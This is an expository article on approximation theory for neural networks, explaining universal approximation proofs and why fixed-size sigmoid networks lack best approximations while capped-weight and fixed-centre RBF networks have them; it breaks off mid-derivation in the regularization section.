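# Neural networks as universal approximators and the best-approximation property

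## What it means to approximate a function, and to do it best

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, and training adjusts them to bring the network close to an unknown function that lies behind some data. Approximation theory, the branch of mathematics about replacing complicated functions with simpler ones, studies two properties of such networks. A family of networks is a universal approximator if it contains networks as close as one likes to every continuous function, provided the networks may grow. A set of networks, such as all those of a given size, has the best-approximation property if, for every target function, it contains a network at least as close to the target as any other in the set. *Networks and the Best Approximation Property* (Girosi and Poggio, 1989) is a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that became a journal article in 1990. It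 argued that the second property is more informative about a family than the first, and proved that the most popular networks of the day lack it.

### A network as one member of a set

A network with one hidden layer takes an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and returns

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+\theta_i).$$

Each of the $m$ terms comes from one hidden unit. The unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $w_i$, adds an offset $\theta_i$, and applies the activation function $\sigma$, a one-variable function that all the units share. The network then multiplies each unit's result by a coefficient $c_i$ and adds them up. Common choices of $\sigma$ are the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-t})$, a smooth S-curve rising from 0 to 1; the threshold, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $t=0$; and the ReLU, $\max(t,0)$. Radial basis function (RBF) networks also add up weighted hidden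 units, but each unit is a bump that depends only on the distance from $x$ to a point called its centre.

The designer fixes $\sigma$ and $m$ in advance, which leaves $m(d+2)$ free numbers, usually called the weights. Each setting of the weights gives one function. For example, a network with one input and two sigmoid units has six weights, and one setting gives $\sigma(10x)-\sigma(10x-10)$, a smooth plateau that is close to 1 in the middle of the interval from 0 to 1 and close to 0 well outside it. Other settings shift the plateau, stretch it, or turn it into a slope. The functions given by all possible weights form a set, $\Sigma_m$, and approximating a target with a network of $m$ units means searching that set.

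Two different settings of the weights can give the same function (swap the two units, for instance), so Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, distinguish strictly between the weights and the function they produce. Adding two networks of $m$ units gives a network of up to $2m$ units, which will usually not be in $\Sigma_m$. Petersen and colleagues proved that for every activation function in common use, even the midpoint between two members of the set can fall outside it, whereas a line or a plane contains the midpoint of any two of its points.

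### Two ways to measure the gap

"Close" needs a measure of distance. The uniform error between $f$ and $g$ is the largest gap $|f(x)-g(x)|$ anywhere on the region of interest. The $L^p$ error averages instead:

$$\|f-g\|_p=\Big(\int |f(x)-g(x)|^p\,dx\Big)^{1/p},$$

and on an interval of length 1 the case $p=2$ is the familiar root-mean-square error.

The uniform error and the $L^2$ error can differ greatly. Suppose the target is zero on the interval from 0 to 1, and the approximation is also zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 on a base of width 0.01. The uniform error is 1, while the $L^2$ error is about 0.058. If the base narrows to 0.0001, the $L^2$ error drops to about 0.006, but the uniform error is still 1. So a sequence of ever thinner spikes converges to zero in $L^2$ but not uniformly. On a bounded region, uniform convergence does imply $L^2$ convergence, since a function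 that is close everywhere is also close on average.

Both measures are norms, written $\|f-g\|$ when it does not matter which one is meant. The discussion below uses two properties of a norm. The distance between two functions is 0 only if they are identical, and the distance from $f$ to $g$ is never greater than the distance from $f$ to a third function $h$ plus the distance from $h$ to $g$.

### Close, and closest

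A family of networks is a universal approximator if, for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some network in the family has uniform error below $\varepsilon$. In other words, the family is dense in the continuous functions. The number of units can depend on the function and on $\varepsilon$, with no fixed upper limit.

Polynomials are dense in the same sense, by a classical theorem of Weierstrass, so Girosi and Poggio call this density the "Weierstrass property". They object that it is of little use for choosing between approximation methods because nearly all of them have it, including sums of sines and cosines and networks with almost any nonlinear hidden unit.

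Best approximation is a different matter. For a set $A$ and a target $f$, write

$$d(f,A)=\inf_{a\in A}\|f-a\|.$$

The infimum is the greatest lower bound, meaning that no member of $A$ has a smaller error and some members have errors arbitrarily close to it. A best approximation is a member $a_0$ whose error equals $d(f,A)$. The set $A$ has the best-approximation property if every target has at least one best approximation. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) still lists density and best approximation as separate questions, and an example with ordinary numbers shows why.

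The rational numbers 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on come arbitrarily close to $\sqrt2$. But no rational number is closest, because $\sqrt2$ is irrational and for any fraction there is another one nearer to it. The infimum of the distances is 0, and no rational number attains it. Every real number has a nearest whole number (2.5 has two), but whole numbers don't come arbitrarily close to $\sqrt2$, since the nearest, 1, is about 0.41 away. So the existence of arbitrarily close approximations doesn't imply the existence of a best one, or vice versa.

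The same thing happens with the set of networks of all sizes. If this set is dense, then $d(f,A)=0$ for every continuous target, and a target that no finite network reproduces exactly has no best approximation. Asking for a closest network therefore only makes sense once the size has a limit. Limiting the denominator of a fraction guarantees a closest one to $\sqrt2$, because only finitely many such fractions lie near $\sqrt2$. With denominators up to 1,000, the closest is 1393/985. Fixing the number of hidden units does not give the same guarantee for networks of sigmoid units.

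A best approximation can exist without being unique. A point off a straight line in the plane has exactly one nearest point on the line, found by drawing the perpendicular. But every point on a circle is equally near the centre, so all of them are best approximations to it. If the target moves slightly to the right of the centre, the rightmost point becomes the only nearest one, and if it moves slightly to the left, the leftmost point does. A tiny change in the target can therefore move the best approximation to the opposite side of the circle. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, treat continuous selection, meaning a continuous rule for choosing best approximations, as a third property.

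Uniqueness also depends on the norm. If distance in the plane is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, which is the uniform error for lists of two numbers, then the point $(0,1)$ is at distance 1 from every point of the horizontal axis between $-1$ and $1$. No point of the axis is closer, so even a straight line can contain a whole segment of nearest points.

### Closed sets and compact sets

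A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The rationals are not closed, because 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … converges to $\sqrt{2}$, which is irrational. Girosi and Poggio start from the fact that a set with the best-approximation property must be closed. To prove this, suppose $A$ has the property and its members $a_1,a_2,\dots$ converge to some $f$. Then $\|f-a_n\|$ tends to 0, so the distance $d(f,A)$ from $f$ to $A$ is 0. Some $a_0$ in $A$ attains that distance, so $\|f-a_0\|=0$. Only identical functions lie at distance 0, so $f=a_0$ and $f$ is in $A$.

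By the contrapositive, a set of networks lacks the best-approximation property if some sequence of them converges to a function that no network of that size can produce. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, still pose the problem in this form and trace it back to the search for a best approximating network. The choice of norm matters here as well, because the more sequences converge, the more limits a set must contain to be closed. The thin spikes, for example, converge under one norm but not the other.

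Being closed is not sufficient, though. Girosi and Poggio state this without an example, but sine waves supply one. On the interval from 0 to 1, take the functions

$$a_n(x)=\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\sqrt2\,\sin(n\pi x),\qquad n=1,2,3,\dots$$

The root-mean-square size of $a_n$ is exactly $1+1/n$. Any two of these waves are more than $\sqrt2$ apart in $L^2$, so a sequence of them converges only if it eventually repeats a single wave. The set is therefore closed. If the target is the zero function, the errors are 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, which approach 1 but never reach it, so the set contains no best approximation.

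The waves lack compactness, which would guarantee a best approximation. A set is compact if every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member. For a compact set $A$ and a target $f$, there are members $a_n$ whose errors tend to $d(f,A)$, and some subsequence of them converges to a member $a_0$. The error changes continuously across the set, so the error of $a_0$ is exactly $d(f,A)$, and $a_0$ is a best approximation.

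In the plane, or in any space of finitely many dimensions, every closed and bounded set is compact, so a drawing on paper can't show a set that is closed and bounded but not compact. Spaces of functions have infinitely many dimensions, and there a closed and bounded set need not be compact. A set can also have a point nearest to the target without being compact. A straight line is unbounded and therefore not compact, but points on it that are farther from the target than some first guess cannot be nearest, and the remaining points form a compact segment, which contains a nearest point.

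With networks, that last argument may fail, because two hidden units can have enormous coefficients of opposite sign and still add up to a modest function. Keeping only the networks near the target therefore does not keep the weights small. Capping the weights guarantees that a best network exists for the continuous activation functions in common use. Petersen and Zech explain that the weights below a cap form a closed, bounded set in finitely many dimensions, which is therefore compact. A small change in the weights changes the function only a little, so the resulting set of functions is compact too.

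When a target has no best approximation in the uncapped set, any sequence of networks whose errors approach the infimum must have weights that grow without bound. If the weights stayed below some cap, the networks would lie in a compact set, so the sequence would have a limit point there, and that limit would be a best approximation. Petersen and colleagues call this exploding weights and regard it as the practical drawback of a set that is not closed, since very large coefficients make numerical training unstable.

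### Three reasons a trained network is wrong

So far the target was a known function. In practice there are only examples of it, and an algorithm of limited patience. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the resulting error into three parts. Let $E(f)$ be the expected error of $f$ on new data, $f^*$ the best predictor of any kind, $f^*_F$ the best one in the chosen family $F$, $f_n$ the member of $F$ that fits the $n$ available examples best, and $\tilde f_n$ the one that training actually returns. Then

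$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)=\big[E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)\big]+\big[E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)\big]+\big[E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)\big].$$

The brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error; Bottou and Bousquet average each of them over the random draw of the examples. Suppose the true function is $y=x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the inputs are spread evenly, and the family consists of straight lines. The line with the smallest root-mean-square error is $y=x-\tfrac16$. Its error, about 0.075, is the approximation error, which no amount of data or computing will reduce. Fitting a line to twenty noisy measurements will give a somewhat different line, and that difference is the estimation error. If the fitting procedure stops early, it returns yet another line, and the loss from stopping is the optimization error. Replacing lines with parabolas would remove the approximation error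 but add a third coefficient to estimate from the same twenty points. More examples shrink the estimation error but take more computing time.

Approximation theory studies the first bracket. For squared error, that bracket is the squared $L^2$ distance from the target to the family, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

Bottou and Bousquet assume "for simplicity" that $f^*_F$ exists and is unique. The best-approximation property concerns whether it exists. The error decomposition still holds without this assumption if the infimum of $E$ over the family replaces $E(f^*_F)$, as in Petersen and Zech. A missing best approximation therefore adds no fourth kind of error, but it does cause trouble in the weights.

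### The question in 1989

By the autumn of 1989 several groups had proved that networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units are universal approximators. That July, in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, Poggio and Girosi (1989) had treated learning from examples as approximating a function. They separated the question of which functions a given kind of network can represent well from the problems of finding the weights and building fast hardware. They also remarked that, apart from universality, little was known about the properties of sums of sigmoids. In their October memo, Girosi and Poggio asked whether, with the number of hidden units fixed, the set of networks contains a closest one to every continuous target. They found that it does for RBF networks with fixed centres but not for sigmoid networks. They had not explored the practical consequences, but guessed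 that the defect was related to weights whose exact values hardly affect the output. They also conceded that a scheme without best approximations may be the right one to use if it comes almost as close with much less computation.

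## Sigmoid networks: universal, but with no best approximation at a fixed size

A sigmoid with a large input weight is nearly a step. The function $\sigma(200(x-0.5))$ rises from 0.01 to 0.99 over an interval of about 0.05 around $x=0.5$ and is almost flat elsewhere. A sum of such steps is a staircase, and with enough small steps it can approximate any continuous function of one variable.

### Building a function from steps

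A staircase function can approximate $f(x)=x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with a uniform error of 0.05. It starts at the constant 0.05, which one hidden unit with zero input weight provides, and rises by 0.1 at each of the nine points where $x^2$ equals 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 ($x\approx0.32,\ 0.45,\dots,\ 0.95$). Between neighbouring steps, $x^2$ rises by 0.1 and crosses the staircase's level halfway through that rise, so the gap never exceeds 0.05. If each step is a sigmoid with input weight 200, it rises over such a short interval that the uniform error is still about 0.05. This network has ten hidden units. A hundred units, with steps of height 0.01 and input weights of about 2,000, reduce the error to about 0.005.

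The same recipe works for every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. Such a function changes little over a short enough distance, so one can cut the interval into pieces on which it varies by less than the tolerance and put one step at each cut.

With several inputs, a hidden unit responds only to the single number $w\cdot x$. Its step therefore runs along a whole line or plane, and no single unit can make a local change to the function. Products show how to get around this. Since

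$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2,$$

a function that really involves both variables is a sum of one-variable functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. A staircase can approximate each of the two squares. On the unit square, thirteen steps and a constant bring the uniform error for $x_1x_2$ to about 0.1. Petersen and Zech prove the general fact, that powers of the form $(w\cdot x)^k$ add up to every polynomial in any number of variables. Polynomials come arbitrarily close to every continuous function, by Weierstrass's theorem, and staircases come arbitrarily close to the powers, so sigmoid networks are universal approximators for any number of inputs.

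### Cybenko's proof

The 1989 proofs used different methods. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, argued by contradiction and did not construct an approximating network. The result holds for every continuous function $\sigma$ that tends to 1 at $+\infty$ and to 0 at $-\infty$, even if $\sigma$ is not monotonic.

Suppose that the sums of sigmoids, taken with any number of units, stay some fixed distance away from a continuous function on the unit cube. Sums of sigmoids form a linear space, because adding two of them gives another. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard tool of functional analysis, then guarantees a linear rule that assigns a number to each continuous function, gives 0 for every sum of sigmoids, and is not 0 for all functions. By a theorem of Riesz, any such rule amounts to integrating against a signed measure $\mu$, which one can picture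 as positive and negative mass spread over the cube. So there is a $\mu$, not identically zero, with

$$\int\sigma(w\cdot x+\theta)\,d\mu(x)=0\quad\text{for all } w \text{ and } \theta.$$

Cybenko calls $\sigma$ *discriminatory* if only the zero measure satisfies this equation. The rest of the proof shows that sigmoids are discriminatory.

Now steepen the sigmoid. Replace the argument by $\lambda(w\cdot x+\theta)+\varphi$ and let $\lambda$ grow. The unit tends to 1 on one side of the plane $w\cdot x+\theta=0$, to 0 on the other side, and to $\sigma(\varphi)$ on the plane itself. The integrals are all 0, so their limit is too:

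$$\mu(\text{half-space})+\sigma(\varphi)\,\mu(\text{plane})=0\quad\text{for every }\varphi.$$

As $\varphi$ goes to $-\infty$ the second term vanishes, so every half-space has net mass 0, and so does every plane. This would finish the proof if all the mass were positive, but positive and negative mass could cancel within a half-space, so Cybenko needs one more step. Subtracting one half-space from a parallel one leaves a slab, so slabs also have net mass 0. The waves $\cos(w\cdot x)$ and $\sin(w\cdot x)$ are limits of functions that are constant on thin parallel slabs, so their integrals against $\mu$ are also 0. The integrals for all $w$ make up the Fourier transform of $\mu$, and a measure whose Fourier transform is zero is itself zero, which contradicts the choice of $\mu$.

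Cybenko was interested in classification, where engineers had asked for years which regions of input space a network with one hidden layer could tell apart. A function that equals 1 on a region and 0 off it jumps at the boundary, so no continuous network can approximate it with small uniform error. But Cybenko showed that for any closed region $D$ and any distance $\varepsilon > 0$, some network classifies every point correctly, except possibly those outside $D$ but within $\varepsilon$ of it. Here an output of at least one half means "inside".

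Ken-ichi Funahashi published a proof in the same year, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Mhaskar and colleagues describe how the methods differed. Funahashi wrote the target as an integral over infinitely many hidden units, then replaced the integral with a finite sum. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which extends Weierstrass's result from polynomials to other families that contain the products of their members. Sums of cosines form such a family, because the product of two cosines is half the sum of two others, and sums of steps can approximate a cosine. Their result covers all "squashing" functions, which rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling and may have jumps.

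Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* that Norbert Wiener had essentially proved a version of the universal approximation theorem earlier, in his work on what are now called Tauberian theorems. His version covers functions on the real line, with error measured in $L^1$ or $L^2$. Cybenko also used Wiener's theorem to show that any integrable activation function with a non-zero integral suffices for universal approximation in $L^1$.

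### Every activation function except polynomials

Each of these proofs assumed something about the shape of the activation function, and later proofs removed these assumptions over the next four years. Hornik (1991) showed that any bounded, nonconstant activation function is enough for error measured in $L^p$, and that any continuous, bounded, nonconstant one is enough for uniform error. The ReLU is unbounded, so neither result covers it.

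Suppose the activation function $\sigma$ is bounded on every bounded interval, and its points of discontinuity, together with their limit points, have total length zero. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that networks with one hidden layer of $\sigma$ units are then universal approximators if and only if no polynomial equals $\sigma$ everywhere outside a set of length zero. The boundedness and discontinuity conditions hold for every activation function in practical use, including the threshold.

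Networks with a polynomial activation are not universal. If $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $k$, then $\sigma(w\cdot x+\theta)$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the inputs, and adding more units never raises the degree. With $\sigma(t)=t^2$, networks of every size produce only polynomials of degree at most 2. The closest such polynomial to $x^3$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1 is $0.75x$, whose uniform error is 0.25, so no number of hidden units can bring the error below 0.25.

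The offset $\theta$ is essential for some functions $\sigma$. Leshno and colleagues give the example $\sigma(t)=\sin t$. Without offsets, every sum of functions $\sin(wx)$ is odd (its value at $-x$ is minus its value at $x$), so it cannot approximate $\cos x$ near $x=0$. An offset of $\pi/2$ turns the sine into a cosine. For some other functions, such as $e^t$, offsets make no difference, since $e^{wx+\theta}$ is a multiple of $e^{wx}$.

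### What universality leaves open

None of these theorems bounds the number of hidden units needed. Cybenko raised this question at the end of the 1989 article and suspected that most approximation problems "will require astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality. Later work gave far more precise answers, which depend heavily on the class of target functions. The number of units can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. Leshno and colleagues remark that one can design a continuous activation function so that a single unit comes arbitrarily close to any continuous function of one variable on any interval. The difficulty then lies entirely in the weights, which have to encode the target function.

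The theorems don't help in finding the weights either. The staircase for $x^2$ used the exact points where $x^2$ crosses 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and someone who already knows those points doesn't need a network. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White had asked whether the practical successes of networks reflected some deep capability or were "merely flukes". Universality only guarantees that when a network fails at a task with a continuous target, some network of the same kind, perhaps a larger one, could do it. It can't explain why networks succeed where another method fails if that method is also universal, as polynomials are.

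### A limit that no sigmoid network reaches

Now fix the number of hidden units at $m$ and write $\Sigma_m$, as before, for the set of functions that sigmoid networks of that size can produce. Proposition 4.1 of Girosi and Poggio states that $\Sigma_m$ lacks the best-approximation property for every $m\ge2$. Since a set with the property must be closed, it is enough to find a sequence in $\Sigma_m$ whose limit lies outside it. They used two units with the same input weights, slightly different offsets, and large output weights of opposite sign:

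$$f_\delta(x)=\frac1\delta\,\sigma(w\cdot x+\theta+\delta)-\frac1\delta\,\sigma(w\cdot x+\theta).$$

This is the quotient that defines a derivative. As $\delta$ shrinks, it converges to

$$g(x)=\sigma'(w\cdot x+\theta)=\frac{1}{2\,(1+\cosh(w\cdot x+\theta))},$$

a smooth symmetric bump of height 1/4.

The convergence is uniform. The difference between the quotient and the derivative is at most $\delta/2$ times the largest value of $|\sigma''|$, which is $1/(6\sqrt3)\approx0.096$. So the uniform error is about $0.048\,\delta$, while the output weights are $\pm1/\delta$. Most of this error arises because $f_\delta$ is very nearly the bump shifted by $\delta/2$. Placing the two offsets symmetrically, at $\theta+\delta/2$ and $\theta-\delta/2$, removes the shift and leaves an error of about $\delta^2/192$.

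| Shift $\delta$ | Output weights | Error, offsets as in the memo | Error, symmetric offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±10 | 0.0048 | 0.000052 |
| 0.01 | ±100 | 0.00048 | 0.00000052 |
| 0.001 | ±1,000 | 0.000048 | 0.0000000052 |

For the proposition to follow, $g$ must lie outside $\Sigma_m$. Girosi and Poggio assert this without proof, and it does need one, since a network with many units might conceivably add up to the bump exactly. Complex numbers supply the argument. Take one input with $w=1$ and $\theta=0$. (With more inputs, the same reasoning applies along a line in the direction of $w$.) Suppose that on some interval

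$$\sigma'(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,\sigma(w_ix+\theta_i).$$

Both sides still make sense when $x$ is a complex number $z$. If two functions built in this way agree on an interval of the real line, they agree throughout the complex plane except at their poles, the isolated points where they become infinite. Comparing the poles of the two sides gives a contradiction.

The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ becomes infinite where $e^{-z}=-1$, and $z=i\pi$ is one such point. Close to it, $1+e^{-z}$ is approximately $z-i\pi$, so

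$$\sigma(z)\approx\frac{1}{z-i\pi},\qquad \sigma'(z)\approx-\frac{1}{(z-i\pi)^2}.$$

At a small distance $r$ from $i\pi$, the sigmoid therefore has size about $1/r$ (a simple pole) and its derivative about $1/r^2$ (a double pole). Each hidden unit $\sigma(w_iz+\theta_i)$ is a shifted and rescaled sigmoid, so near $i\pi$ it either stays bounded or grows like $1/(|w_i|r)$. The sum then grows no faster than $C/r$, where $C$ depends on the weights. For small enough $r$, $1/r^2$ is larger than $C/r$, so the two sides can't be equal.

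The argument does not depend on $m$, so the bump is outside $\Sigma_m$ for every $m$. But networks with two units can approximate it arbitrarily well, so its distance from $\Sigma_2$ is 0. Since no network attains that distance, no best approximation exists. The same is true for $L^p$ error, because uniform convergence on a bounded region implies $L^p$ convergence.

An algorithm that searches for the closest network faces an error surface with a long valley that slopes gently downwards forever. In the table, with symmetric offsets, the output weights in the first two rows differ by a factor of ten, yet the networks' outputs differ by less than 0.0001 everywhere. This fits Girosi and Poggio's guess that the missing best approximation goes together with weights whose exact values hardly matter. How much harm it does depends on the accuracy wanted. Output weights of about 7 already give an error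 of 0.0001 on this target, which is good enough for most purposes. Pushing much further runs into rounding error. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so each sigmoid value carries a rounding error of up to about 0.00000003. With $\delta=0.0001$ the output weights magnify those errors ten thousand times, to a few ten-thousandths, far more than the error that shrinking $\delta$ was supposed to remove.

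### Lines, parabolas and exponentials

The bump may look like a specially chosen target, but much plainer functions behave in the same way. Near $t=0$ the sigmoid is almost straight, with slope 1/4, so two units can imitate the line $y=x$:

$$\frac4h\,\sigma(hx)-\frac4h\,\sigma(0)\;\to\;x\quad\text{as } h\to0.$$

On the interval from $-1$ to 1 the error is about $h^2/12$, which goes to zero as $h$ does. For example, $h=0.1$ gives output weights of $\pm40$ and an error of 0.0008. No finite sigmoid network equals the line on that interval. If one did, it would equal $x$ on the whole real line, as above, which is impossible because a finite sum of sigmoids is bounded and $x$ is not. The line therefore has no best approximation by sigmoid networks of any fixed size with two or more units.

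Proposition 4.1 starts at $m=2$, but a single unit has the same defect. Far to the left, the sigmoid looks like an exponential, and

$$e^{n}\,\sigma(x-n)=\frac{1}{e^{-n}+e^{-x}}\;\to\;e^x\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

At $n=10$ the error on the interval from 0 to 1 is about 0.0003, and the output weight is about 22,000. The output weight and the offset both grow without bound as $n$ increases. In $L^p$ error the input weight can also grow without bound, since $\sigma(kx)$ converges to the threshold function as $k$ grows. The $L^2$ error on the interval from $-1$ to 1 is about $0.62/\sqrt k$, which is 0.062 for $k=100$. No sigmoid network equals the limit, because the limit has a jump. In uniform error $\sigma(kx)$ does not converge to the threshold function, because the sigmoid is continuous and passes through values halfway up the jump.

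### The same limit as a proof of universality

In the line example the shift was in the input weight and not in the offset. In general,

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x+\theta)-\sigma(wx+\theta)}{h}\;\to\;x\,\sigma'(wx+\theta)\quad\text{as } h\to0,$$

and at $w=0$ the right-hand side is the number $\sigma'(\theta)$ times $x$. Differentiating $k$ times with respect to $w$ and then setting $w=0$ gives $\sigma^{(k)}(\theta)\,x^k$, where $\sigma^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative. As long as that number is not zero, dividing by it leaves $x^k$ itself. So $k+1$ hidden units can come arbitrarily close to the power $x^k$.

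For $k=2$ and $\theta=-1$, where $\sigma''(-1)\approx0.091$, the three-unit network is

$$\frac{\sigma(hx-1)-2\,\sigma(-1)+\sigma(-hx-1)}{0.091\,h^2}.$$

With $h=0.5$ its output weights are about 44, $-88$ and 44, and it is within about 0.03 of $x^2$ everywhere from $-1$ to 1. The ten-unit staircase had a larger error, 0.05, on half that interval. With $h=0.1$ the error falls to about 0.001 and the weights rise to 1,100 and $-2,200$. To reach an error of one in a million, the same three units need weights above a million. Greater accuracy therefore requires larger weights that cancel more precisely, rather than more units as in the staircase.

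Leshno and colleagues built their universality proof on this limit. If $\sigma$ has derivatives of every order and is not a polynomial, then for each $k$ there is some $\theta$ with $\sigma^{(k)}(\theta)\neq0$, because a function whose $k$-th derivative is zero everywhere is a polynomial. (That is why $\theta=0$ would not do for the parabola, since $\sigma''(0)=0$.) Networks therefore come arbitrarily close to every power of $x$, hence to every polynomial, and Weierstrass's theorem does the rest. Petersen and Zech check that the convergence is uniform on bounded intervals, as the argument requires. Mhaskar and colleagues show that it works directly for several inputs, too, by differentiating with respect to each input weight separately. Four units, for example, suffice for $x_1x_2$:

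$$\frac{\sigma(hx_1+hx_2+\theta)-\sigma(hx_1+\theta)-\sigma(hx_2+\theta)+\sigma(\theta)}{h^2\,\sigma''(\theta)}\;\to\;x_1x_2.$$

The ReLU and the threshold don't have derivatives of every order, so Leshno and colleagues first smooth them by averaging slightly shifted copies of $\sigma$, weighted by a smooth bump. The smoothed function has derivatives of every order. It is an integral over the shifts, and a finite sum of shifted copies, which is itself a network, approximates it as closely as one likes. If some bump gives a smoothed function that is not a polynomial, the limit argument applies to that function. Leshno and colleagues prove that if every bump gives a polynomial, the degrees of these polynomials have a common upper limit and $\sigma$ must itself be a polynomial.

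The set of functions that a fixed number of smooth units can compute is not closed. This is why it lacks the best-approximation property, and it is also a reason why a growing number of units can approximate everything. According to *Best approximation by Heaviside perceptron networks* (Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt, 2000), Girosi and Poggio first observed that these sets are not closed, and Leshno and colleagues later used this to prove universality.

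### Capping the weights

In every example so far, some weight had to grow without bound for the error to approach its infimum. Capping the weights makes the set of networks compact, so a best approximation exists again. Kůrková (1994) proved this in *Approximation of Functions by Perceptron Networks with Bounded Number of Hidden Units*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1995. The result holds for every bounded, continuous activation function, both in uniform error and in $L^p$, given at most $k$ hidden units and a cap $a$ on the size of all weights and offsets.

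Kůrková's proof relies on Ascoli's theorem, which gives a test for compactness in spaces of continuous functions. The family must be closed, which the cap ensures, and its members must share a bound on their values and a limit on how fast they can change. Each sigmoid unit has values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most a quarter of its input weight, so a network of $k$ units with cap $a$ has values of at most $ka$ and a slope of at most $ka^2/4$, both in absolute value. With two units and a cap of 10, the values lie between $-20$ and 20 and the slope is at most 50.

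For the bump $\sigma'$, a cap of 10 thus guarantees a closest two-unit network, with an error of at most about 0.00005 by the table above. A cap of 100 also guarantees one, with an error of at most about 0.0000005. The error is never 0 under any cap, and a sufficiently higher cap always allows a smaller error, so the best network for such a target depends on the cap the designer chose. The theorem guarantees only that a best network exists. Kůrková notes that its weights need not be unique, and the theorem does not guarantee that the best network varies continuously with the target.

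Networks with capped weights are still universal if the number of units may grow. Kůrková reports that Stinchcombe and White had already proved this for a cap that depends on the activation function, and that Hornik later proved it for arbitrarily small caps. A unit with output weight 40 can be replaced by 40 copies with output weight 1, so the two-unit approximation of the line $y=x$ becomes an 80-unit network under a cap of 1. Its input weights were already small. According to Kůrková, little was known in 1994 about how many extra units a given cap requires.

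Instead of capping the weights, many people who train networks add a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error, which has a similar effect. With a continuous activation function, this combined quantity always has a minimum, because beyond a certain size the weights add more to the penalty than they could take off the error. Minimizing it is a slightly different problem from minimizing the error alone, since it trades accuracy on the target against the size of the weights.

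Girosi and Poggio also considered adding the missing limits to the set. Approximation theorists had done this for sums of exponentials $\sum c_ie^{\gamma_ix}$ with adjustable exponents $\gamma_i$. The sum of two exponentials with nearly equal exponents and large opposite coefficients can converge to $x\,e^{\gamma x}$, and best approximations exist once functions of this kind are included. Girosi and Poggio thought such a completion would be very difficult to use for sigmoid networks. The examples above support this view, since the limits of small sigmoid networks include bumps, polynomials and exponentials, as well as jumps when the error is measured in $L^p$.

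### A claim that went too far

Girosi and Poggio proved Proposition 4.1 for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. They also claimed, without proof, that it holds for every other non-trivial activation function and for networks with more hidden layers. The claim about other activation functions is correct for many smooth functions, although the limit they used does not always show it. Their limit is the derivative with respect to the offset. For $\sigma(t)=\sin t$ this is a cosine, which is a sine with another offset and so already a network. Differentiating with respect to the input weight instead gives $x\cos(wx+\theta)$, which is unbounded on the real line and so is not a finite sum of sines.

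The general claim proved false, however. Kainen and colleagues showed that threshold networks have a best approximation at every fixed size in $L^p$ error. Petersen and Zech note that, in uniform error, ReLU networks with one hidden layer form a closed set, while almost all other activation functions in practical use give sets that are not closed. The two-unit construction fails for both thresholds and ReLUs because the quotient has no usable limit. For thresholds, the quotient is a spike of height $1/\delta$ that narrows as $\delta$ shrinks and does not converge to any function. For the ReLU, it approaches a jump, and continuous functions can't converge uniformly to a jump.

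## Radial basis function networks with fixed centres: a best approximation exists

A small sigmoid network can get ever closer to a limit without reaching it because its hidden units can change. Two units can become nearly identical, or one can stretch or shift further and further away, while some weight grows without bound. This cannot happen if the hidden units are fixed and only the output weights change. Girosi and Poggio proved this for a class of networks that Poggio and Girosi had derived three months earlier from the problem of fitting a smooth surface to data. The inputs of the data points determine the hidden units in those networks, so training only has to find the output weights.

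### From a roughness penalty to a network

Finitely many examples never determine a function, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. Anyone who wants to predict values between the points has to assume something about the function. Poggio and Girosi's example of a hopeless case is a telephone directory: knowing many names and numbers does not help with the number of a new name, because similar names don't have similar numbers. The assumption they make is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Following a method that Andrei Tikhonov introduced in 1963, called regularization, they look for the function that minimizes

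$$H[f]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\,\|Pf\|^2 .$$

The sum measures the misfit at the $N$ data points. The operator $P$ takes derivatives, so $\|Pf\|^2$ is large for functions that change quickly. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between misfit and smoothness.

The search runs over all functions with a finite penalty, and networks do not appear in the problem. They appear in the solution. Suppose $f$ is the minimizer, and add to it a small multiple $\varepsilon g$ of any other function $g$. $H$ cannot fall, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero at $\varepsilon=0$, which gives

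$$\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,g(x_i)=\lambda\int Pf\,Pg\,dx=\lambda\int g\,(\hat PPf)\,dx .$$

The last step is integration by parts, which moves the derivatives from $g$ to $f$; $\hat P$ is the operator that results. The left-hand side depends on $g$ only at the data points, and the equation holds for every $g$. So $\hat PPf$ must be zero everywhere except for a spike at each data point:

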